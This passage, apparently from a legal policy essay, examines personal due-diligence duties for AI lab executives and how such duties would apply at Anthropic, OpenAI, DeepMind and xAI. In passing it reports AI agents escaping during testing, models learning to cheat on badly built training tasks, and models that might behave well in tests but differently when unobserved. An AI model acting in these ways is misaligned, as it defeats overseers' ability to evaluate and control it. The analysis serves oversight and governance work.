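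Now suppose the chance is one in 100,000. The safeguard is then worth $500,000, and the lab need not spend more than $1.5 million on it. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell these two cases apart, and the lab that makes the estimate would also have to pay for the safeguard. British inspectors usually avoid this kind of calculation by comparing a business with recognised good practice. For AI, the safety chapter of the EU Code is probably the best starting point, but it leaves companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and there is hardly any good practice yet for setting them.

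Hochul's objection to broad duties without enough detail has some merit. A lab's lawyers could not tell from "reasonably practicable" how many weeks of testing a model needed. Safety law usually handles this by keeping the duty general and putting the detail in approved codes of practice that a regulator can revise. That would require a regulator with enough technical staff to write the codes and notice when a lab had found a danger the codes had missed. New York's new office could become such a regulator, though it will start by administering a law about frameworks and reports.

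An officer duty could start before any of this existed. If California added one to SB 53 as it stands, a chief executive would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the lab followed its framework, reported its incidents and told the truth about both. This would be useful because a lab's staff can drift from a safety framework as easily as stevedores can drift from an exclusion zone. But Gibson was also at fault over the exclusion zone itself, and SB 53 has no equivalent standard for what a framework must achieve. A chief executive could fully comply by verifying that the lab followed every line of a weak framework. Under a general duty, she would also have to ask whether the framework was good enough.

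## Other ways the law reaches AI companies and their leaders

No law yet requires a lab's chief executive to ask whether its safety framework is good enough. She could still be sued or prosecuted under other laws, most of which predate modern AI. The table compares those laws with the officer due-diligence duty.

| | Who can bring a case | What they must prove about the individual | Whom it mainly protects |
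|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer duty** (Australia, New Zealand) | Safety regulators and public prosecutors | They took less care than a reasonable officer would have | Workers and the public |
| **Oversight duty** (Delaware) | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | They neglected oversight in bad faith | The company |
| **Responsible corporate officer doctrine** (US) | Federal prosecutors | They had the authority to prevent or correct the company's offence and did not | Mostly people who buy food and drugs |
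| **Sarbanes-Oxley certification** (US) | The securities regulator and federal prosecutors | For the crime, they certified a report knowing that it fell short | Investors |
| **Online Safety Act** (UK) | Public prosecutors, usually after action by the regulator | They did not take all reasonable steps to make the company answer the regulator | Internet users, indirectly |
| **Injury and consumer protection suits** (US) | Injured people and state attorneys general | Usually, they took part in the harmful conduct | People whom the company hurt or misled |

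### Delaware's oversight duty

OpenAI's main company is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation. Delaware law therefore governs the duties their directors owe the company, wherever the directors work.

Delaware's courts have expected directors to oversee legal compliance since *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had paid doctors for referrals. The law firm Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) explains that a board can breach this duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system for a serious compliance risk, or by setting one up and consciously failing to monitor it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and were not merely careless.

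Such claims rarely got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though food safety was critical to the business. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

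In 2023 the same court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe the duty within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. On this reasoning, the head of security at a lab would have to pass serious warnings about stolen models to the chief executive or the board. But weeks later the court dismissed the whole case, because shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must usually ask the board first, and these shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide.

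A board with a functioning oversight system is protected even when the system works badly. Frantz Ward describes the case over a major hack of the software company SolarWinds. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity and discussed it, but never reported to the full board before the attack. The court found no bad faith. In a 2025 case, by contrast, a drug company's board had no process for seeing the regulator's warning letters, although violations had accumulated for five years, and the court let the claim proceed.

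Suppose a lab's board has a safety committee that meets every quarter, hears that all tests went well and never asks to see a result. The directors would probably not be liable under Delaware law, but under the officer duty they could be guilty of failing to verify what they were told.

The two duties also protect different people. A Delaware oversight claim seeks to recover the company's losses. When Boeing's directors settled such a claim for $237.5 million, their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The passengers' families received none of it and had to bring their own claims. Courts have also mostly limited the Delaware duty to breaches of law and declined to apply it to ordinary business risks, so a lab's board could approve a dangerous but lawful release without breaching the duty. SB 53 narrows that gap a little by making large developers' safety frameworks binding.

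OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue over how directors strike that balance. The shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

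### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has accepted stricter terms than Delaware law requires. Because a charity controlled the business, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object when it restructured in October 2025. In return, it made safety commitments to both.

On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity appoints and removes these directors. Its safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair sits on the charity's board but not on the board of the business.

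Under these terms, directors could not defend an unsafe release by saying it was good for shareholders, which addresses one weakness of the *Caremark* duty. The terms also give named people the power to stop a release, which few laws do. But the commitments bind OpenAI and do not make a committee member liable for approving a release without reading the test results.

Neither attorney general appears to have released OpenAI from the commitments or gone to court to enforce them. The commitments may soon come under more pressure, since OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The sale would bring in new shareholders, whose interests the directors must sometimes disregard.

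### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American law has a crime that resembles the officer duty, though it applies mainly to food and drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug distributor that had shipped mislabelled and substandard products. The jury could not agree whether to convict the company.

*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one, and the regulator wrote to Park about them. He said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, and said that executives in his position must seek out and correct violations and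 set up measures to prevent them.

As Slabe notes, officers in these cases can be liable without committing the violation or even knowing about it, but an officer could avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The penalties can be heavier than Park's. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg producer received three-month jail sentences, although prosecutors did not allege that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

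Like Gibson, Park ran a large company and relied on other people to control its hazards. But Park could be guilty only because Acme had broken food law, whereas an officer can breach the due-diligence duty even if the company has not broken the law. The American doctrine is harsher in one respect, because it does not clearly excuse an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and took ordinary care to do so.

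Congress wrote the responsible corporate officer doctrine into the Clean Water Act, and it could do the same in an AI statute. If it attached the doctrine to a law like SB 53, a chief executive could be guilty whenever her lab broke its safety framework, even if she had carefully checked that the lab was complying. A due-diligence duty, which tests whether the officer took reasonable care, seems fairer for a crime that carries a prison term.

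### Executives who must sign or answer

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they know of no material falsehood in the report, are responsible for the company's internal controls, and have recently evaluated those controls. An executive who knowingly gives a false certification under the Act's criminal section faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation was wilful.

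Having to sign makes it harder for an executive to claim that nobody told her about the controls, but convicting her is still difficult because prosecutors must prove knowledge. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under the criminal section, although all five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

If OpenAI completes its share sale, its chief executive will also have to sign the certificate. It will cover financial reports and disclosures to investors, so a weak test environment will matter only if it makes one of those misleading. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement that the developer was complying with the bill.

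Public statements about safety can also create liability under securities law. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over a published description of the company's security. According to Frantz Ward, Brown's internal presentations had documented the gap between that description and what the company did. A judge let the fraud claims about the description proceed, but the Commission dropped the case in November 2025. A lab's safety framework is a similar document, and the executives of a listed lab would take a legal risk by letting it describe tests that staff skip.

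Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to the officer duty in its wording. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an internet company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then fails to comply, the named manager commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. A company that defies certain orders to protect children also commits a crime, and its leaders can be liable if the crime involved their consent, connivance or neglect, as under section 37 of the 1974 Act.

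A manager named under the UK's Online Safety Act cannot shift responsibility to a committee, which is also the main advantage of the British regime for senior bankers. But this manager's job is to ensure that Ofcom gets accurate answers, so a manager who truthfully reports that a service is dangerous has done that job. The Act as passed also covered only search services and services where users share content with each other, so it reached some chatbots and missed others.

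### Lawsuits and investigations that name AI executives

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months (Fortune, 2025). Other families have since brought similar cases. Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group, describes one whose claims against OpenAI and Altman include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn.

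Several of the suits allege that Altman made the critical decision himself. In the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, Fortune quotes the allegation that Altman "personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product to market". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that he squeezed months of safety testing for the model GPT-4o into a week. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit brought for the son's estate, but he was deciding only whether it could continue alongside a case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

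The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and defective design. The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order halting the development of OpenAI's models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request.

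Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls the state's attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. The approval requirement would give one state court more control over releases than SB 53 gives California. Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the case, was in a close Senate race at the time.

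The plaintiffs in these suits have to show what Altman himself did, because American courts generally hold an executive liable for an injury only if he took part in causing it. Florida alleges that he "actively and personally participated" in the conduct. The rule gives executives a bad incentive, because one who reads the test results and approves the release is easier to sue than one who leaves both to a vice-president. An officer due-diligence duty makes it risky to stay out of the decision as well.

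OpenAI's defence in three other suits, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, could defeat some of these claims whoever the defendant is. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from it.

Criminal inquiries have moved more slowly. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida widened its investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges. The state has not announced any against Altman. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announces a subpoena over the break-in at Hugging Face. Although the title names Altman, the subpoena is addressed to OpenAI, and Slabe says it relies on consumer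 protection law.

Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, the former chief executive of X, and three companies, including his AI developer xAI, under formal investigation. The criminal inquiry concerns alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. Musk did not attend a voluntary interview in April. In late August, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) described a Paris prosecutor as still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. In France, this step requires serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it is not a finding of guilt.

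### Proposals to make companies liable

Most reformers want to hold the company accountable first. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals, an activity so dangerous that it carries strict liability, meaning that people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

Weil's approach has to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion instead. The threat of a trillion-dollar bill would do little to deter a lab worth $50 billion. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages in the smaller case to reflect the disaster the lab had risked. Here those damages could be about $1 billion. This would make labs take near misses seriously, but a jury would have to estimate a probability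 that experts cannot agree on.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for American states. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability when a frontier model causes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries could be added up over a year, so separate chatbot cases might together reach the threshold. Victims and the state's attorney general could sue, and a lab could not shift liability to its customers by contract.

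The second, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It would declare that a frontier model is a product, which would defeat one of OpenAI's arguments, and list what a court should consider in deciding whether a model is defective. A shutdown control that staff could not realistically use would not protect the lab from liability, and testing should cover how controls work in realistic conditions. These provisions apply the idea of checking work as it is actually done. The lab would also have to keep records for six years, including records of decisions to release a model despite known risks. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that their contents were unfavorable to the lab.

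Both bills might reach some executives personally, perhaps by accident. They define a developer to include any person who controls the company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over developing or releasing models. That could include a chief executive, although a court might limit this wording to parent companies because the surrounding words resemble standard language about them. Board members without such authority are expressly excluded. If the wording does cover chief executives, the first bill would make one liable for a catastrophe even if she had done everything right, while a director who had never asked about safety would owe nothing. An officer duty would be more sensible because each person's liability would depend on whether they had exercised due diligence.

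Slabe wants his new corporate crime because damages transfer money without condemning anyone. American law usually holds a company criminally liable for an employee's crime, and English law often does so for a senior manager's, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating the agent as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that this would ignore how good the company's safeguards were and require courts to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harm.

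His alternative copies Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, just as directors in New South Wales once had to prove their own defence. That burden is easier to justify for a company, because it holds the evidence and cannot go to prison.

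Slabe helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia under which officers can be imprisoned for up to 25 years, but the AI offence he proposes has no penalty for officers. He expects a company's conviction to harm its officers' careers and reputations. That may be optimistic for a founder whom shareholders cannot easily remove.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing negligence law can cover more than labs assume. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs did not carry one. A lab could likewise be negligent even if it did what every other lab does, and voluntary standards could help show what it should have done.

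They want labs to document how they look for new dangers and why they accept particular risks, partly to avoid the "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts that researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A federal body could certify these practices. To encourage labs to take part, they suggest capping their liability, as American law does for nuclear operators. The cap would limit what labs pay for the worst accidents, which would remove much of the deterrent that Weil wants. An officer duty could give executives a reason to keep the same records without limiting what victims can recover.

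### What a personal duty would add to strict liability

Strict liability works well when a lab can pay for the harm it causes. The lab pays for every accident, so it has a reason to find good precautions itself, and no regulator has to decide how many weeks of testing are enough. But no lab could pay for the worst disasters, and punitive damages help only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody sues. Hugging Face, as Slabe points out, did not sue over the July break-in and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI.

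A personal duty does not depend on the lab's wealth, and a regulator could enforce it before any agent had escaped. It would also address a conflict between executives and their companies, because a conviction would fall on the executive alone. An executive with a large shareholding may gain billions from being first to release a model, while the damages come later and fall on everyone who owns the company by then.

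However, the fines would compensate almost nobody. Even the maximum for the middle offence in New Zealand would not cover the losses of one badly injured person. If a model caused a disaster even though the lab and its executives had taken all reasonable care, the victims would have no claim for breach of a duty of care. Under strict liability, they could still recover whatever the lab was able to pay.

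A personal duty would also give a lab little reason to build fewer dangerous models. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that people who are liable only for carelessness have no reason to count the harm that remains after they take proper care, so they may do too much of a risky activity. Similarly, an executive who had taken every reasonable step could release a dangerous model without breaching the officer duty. A strictly liable lab would have to pay for the remaining harm too, so it might decide that the model is not worth releasing.

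## Who would owe the duty in a frontier lab, and what they would have to understand

Before deciding whether a lab's leaders had taken reasonable steps, a court would have to decide who, besides the directors, had enough influence over management to count as an officer. That is easy for a port company with one board and one chief executive, but harder for the AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have given people outside the company some control over its board or its releases, while Google DeepMind and xAI belong to much larger businesses. No court has applied the definition of an officer to a lab, so we can only compare it with what is publicly known about how each lab is run.

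### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, would clearly be officers, and so would every other director. Just before the company sold shares to the public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed four other directors. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft.

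The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to keep the company to its public mission. They can elect and remove a majority of the board. In October, one of the four board seats they fill was vacant, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the casting vote.

The trustees are probably not officers. Choosing directors affects who manages a company, not how they manage it, and if that made someone an officer, every majority shareholder would owe the duty. The Australian definition would cover the trustees if the directors usually did what the trustees wanted, for example because the trustees threatened to dismiss anyone who voted for a particular release. New Zealand's definition depends more on a person's position, so a prosecutor there could argue that a standing power to dismiss most of the board is significant influence even if the trustees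 never use it. That argument seems weak as long as the trustees leave release decisions to the board.

The founders have a different kind of power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders therefore win any vote on these matters if they agree among themselves. Anthropic (2026) put 980 million one-vote shares on sale in November. If those had been the only other votes, the founders' share would have carried about 984 million votes.

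A co-founder who leads a small research team would not be an officer just because they have a share of that vote. A co-founder who helps decide which models to train would be an officer because of that job. But if the directors got used to following the founders' wishes, all seven founders could be officers under the Australian definition.

The list of officers could also change without a change in the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but leaving the trust in control once enough founders have left. A trustee who now only elects directors could then become much more involved in running the company.

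Anthropic also has a responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Under the May 2025 version, this person and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether to release it. A court would look at that power to approve rather than the job title. The project manager in *McKie* escaped conviction because somebody else signed off the tenders he prepared, whereas Anthropic's responsible scaling officer signed off decisions that affected the whole business. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, would probably have been an officer anyway because he was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, but a more junior successor with the same power would become an officer by taking the job.

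The researchers who test the models and write up the results would not be officers, just as the safety manager who recommends new forklifts is not one.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman and the other directors of OpenAI's business would be officers. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints them, has its own board, but nearly all of that board's members also sat on the business's board after the October 2025 restructuring.

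The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the safety and security committee. He could attend meetings of the business's board but had no vote. Observing a board gives a person little influence, but his committee's power to halt a release gives its members much more, and probably makes them officers of the business, whichever board they sit on. The court in the HIH case reached a similar result for a member of a parent company's investment committee, even though that committee decided nothing as important to the subsidiary as whether it could sell its main product.

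This seems right, because otherwise the people with the clearest power to stop a dangerous model would owe no duty to use that power carefully. But a law that copied the workplace Acts word for word might not punish them, because those Acts do not make it an offence for a volunteer to breach the officer duty. Legislators had in mind people who run sports clubs in their spare time when they wrote this exemption. If a member of a charity's safety committee took no pay, the exemption would let that member approve a frontier model without reading the test results. An AI law would need to limit the exemption to small organisations, or leave it out.

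### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet and would be an officer of each. The head of Google DeepMind would probably be an officer of Google too. The lab employs only a small fraction of Google's staff, but its work is central to the company, which now builds the lab's models into its main products.

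Whether Alphabet's outside directors owed the duty would depend on which company the law made responsible for safety. If it named only the company that develops the models, they would not owe the duty as officers of Alphabet, but they could owe it if they took part in the developer's decisions. A corporate group could exploit this by putting its lab in a subsidiary with two employees as directors, while the parent decided what to release. Australian law could reach David Ritchie, who ran the group, because he also happened to sit on the subsidiary's board.

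The simplest solution would be to place the company duty on every group company that can decide whether to train or release a model. Workplace law already lets several businesses share a duty. California's SB 53 counts the whole group's revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but leaves the duties with the developer.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal councils approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A prosecutor would therefore have to show what each council member did, as WorkSafe had to with the three Whakaari directors. A law could avoid this by requiring the company to name one executive responsible for each release, as British banks must for each area of their business.

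SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, would clearly be an officer. It is harder to say how much to expect of directors who joined the board to oversee rockets. They would still have to learn about AI, since an officer has to understand the company's actual business. But a careful outside director of a rocket company would rely more on specialists than the person in charge of xAI's models could.

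### Reading a capability test

A lab's director could take the first two steps of due diligence, keeping up to date on safety and understanding the hazards, without knowing how to train a model. But most of what a director hears about a model's hazards comes from tests, and test results are easy to misread.

Directors at every lab should understand a result that the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The five hours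 reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

The meaning of the result depends on how the institute ran the test. The test conditions in the table are from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition | What a director should take from it |
|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The result applies to someone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards, not to an ordinary customer |
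| It planted no route into the network | The models had to find their own way through, which earlier tests did not require |
| A setup error gave the models extra internal access, though no passwords | The test did not measure breaking in from outside |
| No security staff were watching | Nobody learned whether the models could avoid detection |
| The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems | A real network would have more weak points but would also be harder to navigate |
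| An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt | It might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so failing a test does not prove that a model is harmless |

A director would be wrong to conclude that any customer can now hack any company, or to dismiss the result because the safeguards were off. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The director would therefore need to ask how hard those safeguards are to get around, and how well the lab protects the model from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

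Directors also need a little statistics. Suppose a lab tries 100 times to get a model to help with an attack, and the model refuses every time. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass this test about one time in twenty, so the result cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3%. That rate would mean almost 30,000 failures in a million similar requests. A director who knew this would ask how many trials the lab had run and whether they resembled what a determined attacker would do.

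A test result matters to the company mainly because of what its safety framework requires in response. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, and the institute said its own results supported the rating. The framework's April 2025 version required adequate safeguards for a model at that level while OpenAI was still developing it, not just when it went on sale. A director who thought about safety only at launch would have missed this requirement, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in July 2026.

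### Anthropic's threshold

Risk reports are harder to read than test results because they mix evidence with forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

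A director would need to understand that this was not an admission that current models had already sped up research that much, but it was not a formality either, because a lab that expects a dangerous capability should prepare for it before it arrives. Since the policy treats both grounds alike, the director should next ask what the policy now requires and whether the lab has done it.

She should also ask what had changed since the summer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. A director who read only the public version would have been too confident that it hadn't, and directors can ask for the private one.

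Announcing the threshold on the basis of a forecast was cautious, and safety policies should encourage that. It also meant Anthropic did not have to say whether it had crossed the threshold earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's early warning level. A director does not have to decide who is right to see that management should answer the question.

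A director also could not leave the subject to the research staff as a technical matter. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, the hazard is also the business strategy, so a director would have to understand the hazard to understand the strategy.

### How often is often enough

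Safety knowledge usually takes years to go out of date in a warehouse, but in a frontier lab it can take months. In late September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of security patches. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

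A director who had a briefing in September and waited until the end of the year for the next one would have misunderstood the hazards throughout the autumn. An annual course might satisfy the first step in many industries, but a lab's board would do better to tie its briefings to events, such as a new model, a serious incident anywhere in the industry or a surprising result from a government tester. New Zealand's 2026 reform supports this approach by requiring officers to keep their understanding of hazards current.

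### When the experts disagree

The main objection to giving AI executives a duty designed for ports and warehouses is that the hazards of AI models are more disputed. Everyone agrees that a falling container can kill the person underneath it, but specialists disagree about how large some AI hazards are and whether others exist, and their views can change within months.

The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI both support the objection. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

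The AI Security Institute spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, and the models beat it the first time the institute used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". It seems unfair to convict a company director whose background is in film or pharmaceuticals for failing to predict something that the government's own specialists didn't predict.

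However, an officer can meet the duty without predicting correctly. She ought to know what a careful person in the same job would have found out by asking, and such a person could easily find out that experts disagree. If the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, the director has to ask what the lab would do if the highest one were correct, and whether it could do it in time.

Ignorance also becomes harder to excuse as evidence accumulates. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. In mid-November OpenAI published its own "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, and two weeks later the institute published the Zero Energy result. A director at a rival lab might reasonably have been surprised in November, but one who approved a similar model in January 2027 without asking about its hacking ability could not reasonably claim surprise.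 The institute had also raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, and after several forecasts have turned out too low, a careful director should suspect that the next one is too.

This reply is weaker when the important evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could have helped competitors. Anthropic's directors could ask to see that evidence, but directors of other labs could not, so a court could hardly say that those other directors ought to have known about it. Courts also compare an officer with others in the industry, but that would be of limited use when there are only a handful of labs and each keeps its best evidence secret.

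The reply fails altogether for hazards whose existence is still in serious doubt. Some researchers worry that a model could behave well in every test and then act differently once it could avoid detection. If qualified witnesses disagreed about whether a particular model might do this, a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that a careful officer would have recognised the danger. The duty would apply only once the evidence was strong, which for the worst hazards might be after they had caused a disaster.

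Legislators could partly solve this problem by treating a lab's announcement that it had reached a danger threshold as proof that its officers knew of the hazard. Nobody appears to have proposed this for officers. Courts would not have to settle the scientific dispute, but the rule would penalise candour. Anthropic announced its threshold based on a forecast, whereas a lab that waited for firm evidence would protect its executives for longer. The law would therefore also have to cover officers whose lab should have expected to reach the threshold and did not say so, and courts would again have to judge disputed forecasts.

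## Resources, incident reports and verification in a lab

The other four steps of due diligence depend less on disputed science. A director can ask whether the safety team is keeping up with its work, how long an accident went unnoticed, or whether a filter is switched on without knowing whether a model could hide its intentions. No court has applied these steps to a frontier lab, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about their own failures to show what a court would want to know.

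### Enough people, computing power and time

A lab's main resources for controlling risk are safety staff, computing power for tests, and time between finishing a model and releasing it. No law specifies how much of each is enough, and the labs give few figures.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its previous work. But Anthropic does not give the number of people who normally work on safety, or their share of its computing power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the work the company delayed over the summer, does not give these figures either.

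Headcount is a weaker measure of a lab's safety resources than whether safety work keeps up with the work it is supposed to control. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. If a task is badly built, the model can learn to cheat. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and fixed those before returning them to training.

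An officer can follow a backlog of tasks awaiting review without understanding reinforcement learning. She could ask each month how many there are, how long the oldest has waited, and whether any went into training unreviewed. If the backlog grew for three months while she approved a faster training schedule, a prosecutor would have a fairly simple case. Anthropic has found that tasks a model cannot complete without cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour later. These tasks resemble warehouse loading targets that drivers can meet only by speeding.

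A company can also spend heavily on safety and still miss the hazard that causes its next accident. Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The intrusions it disclosed in July happened during such tests. An officer therefore has to ask which hazards the money is being spent on, as well as how much is being spent.

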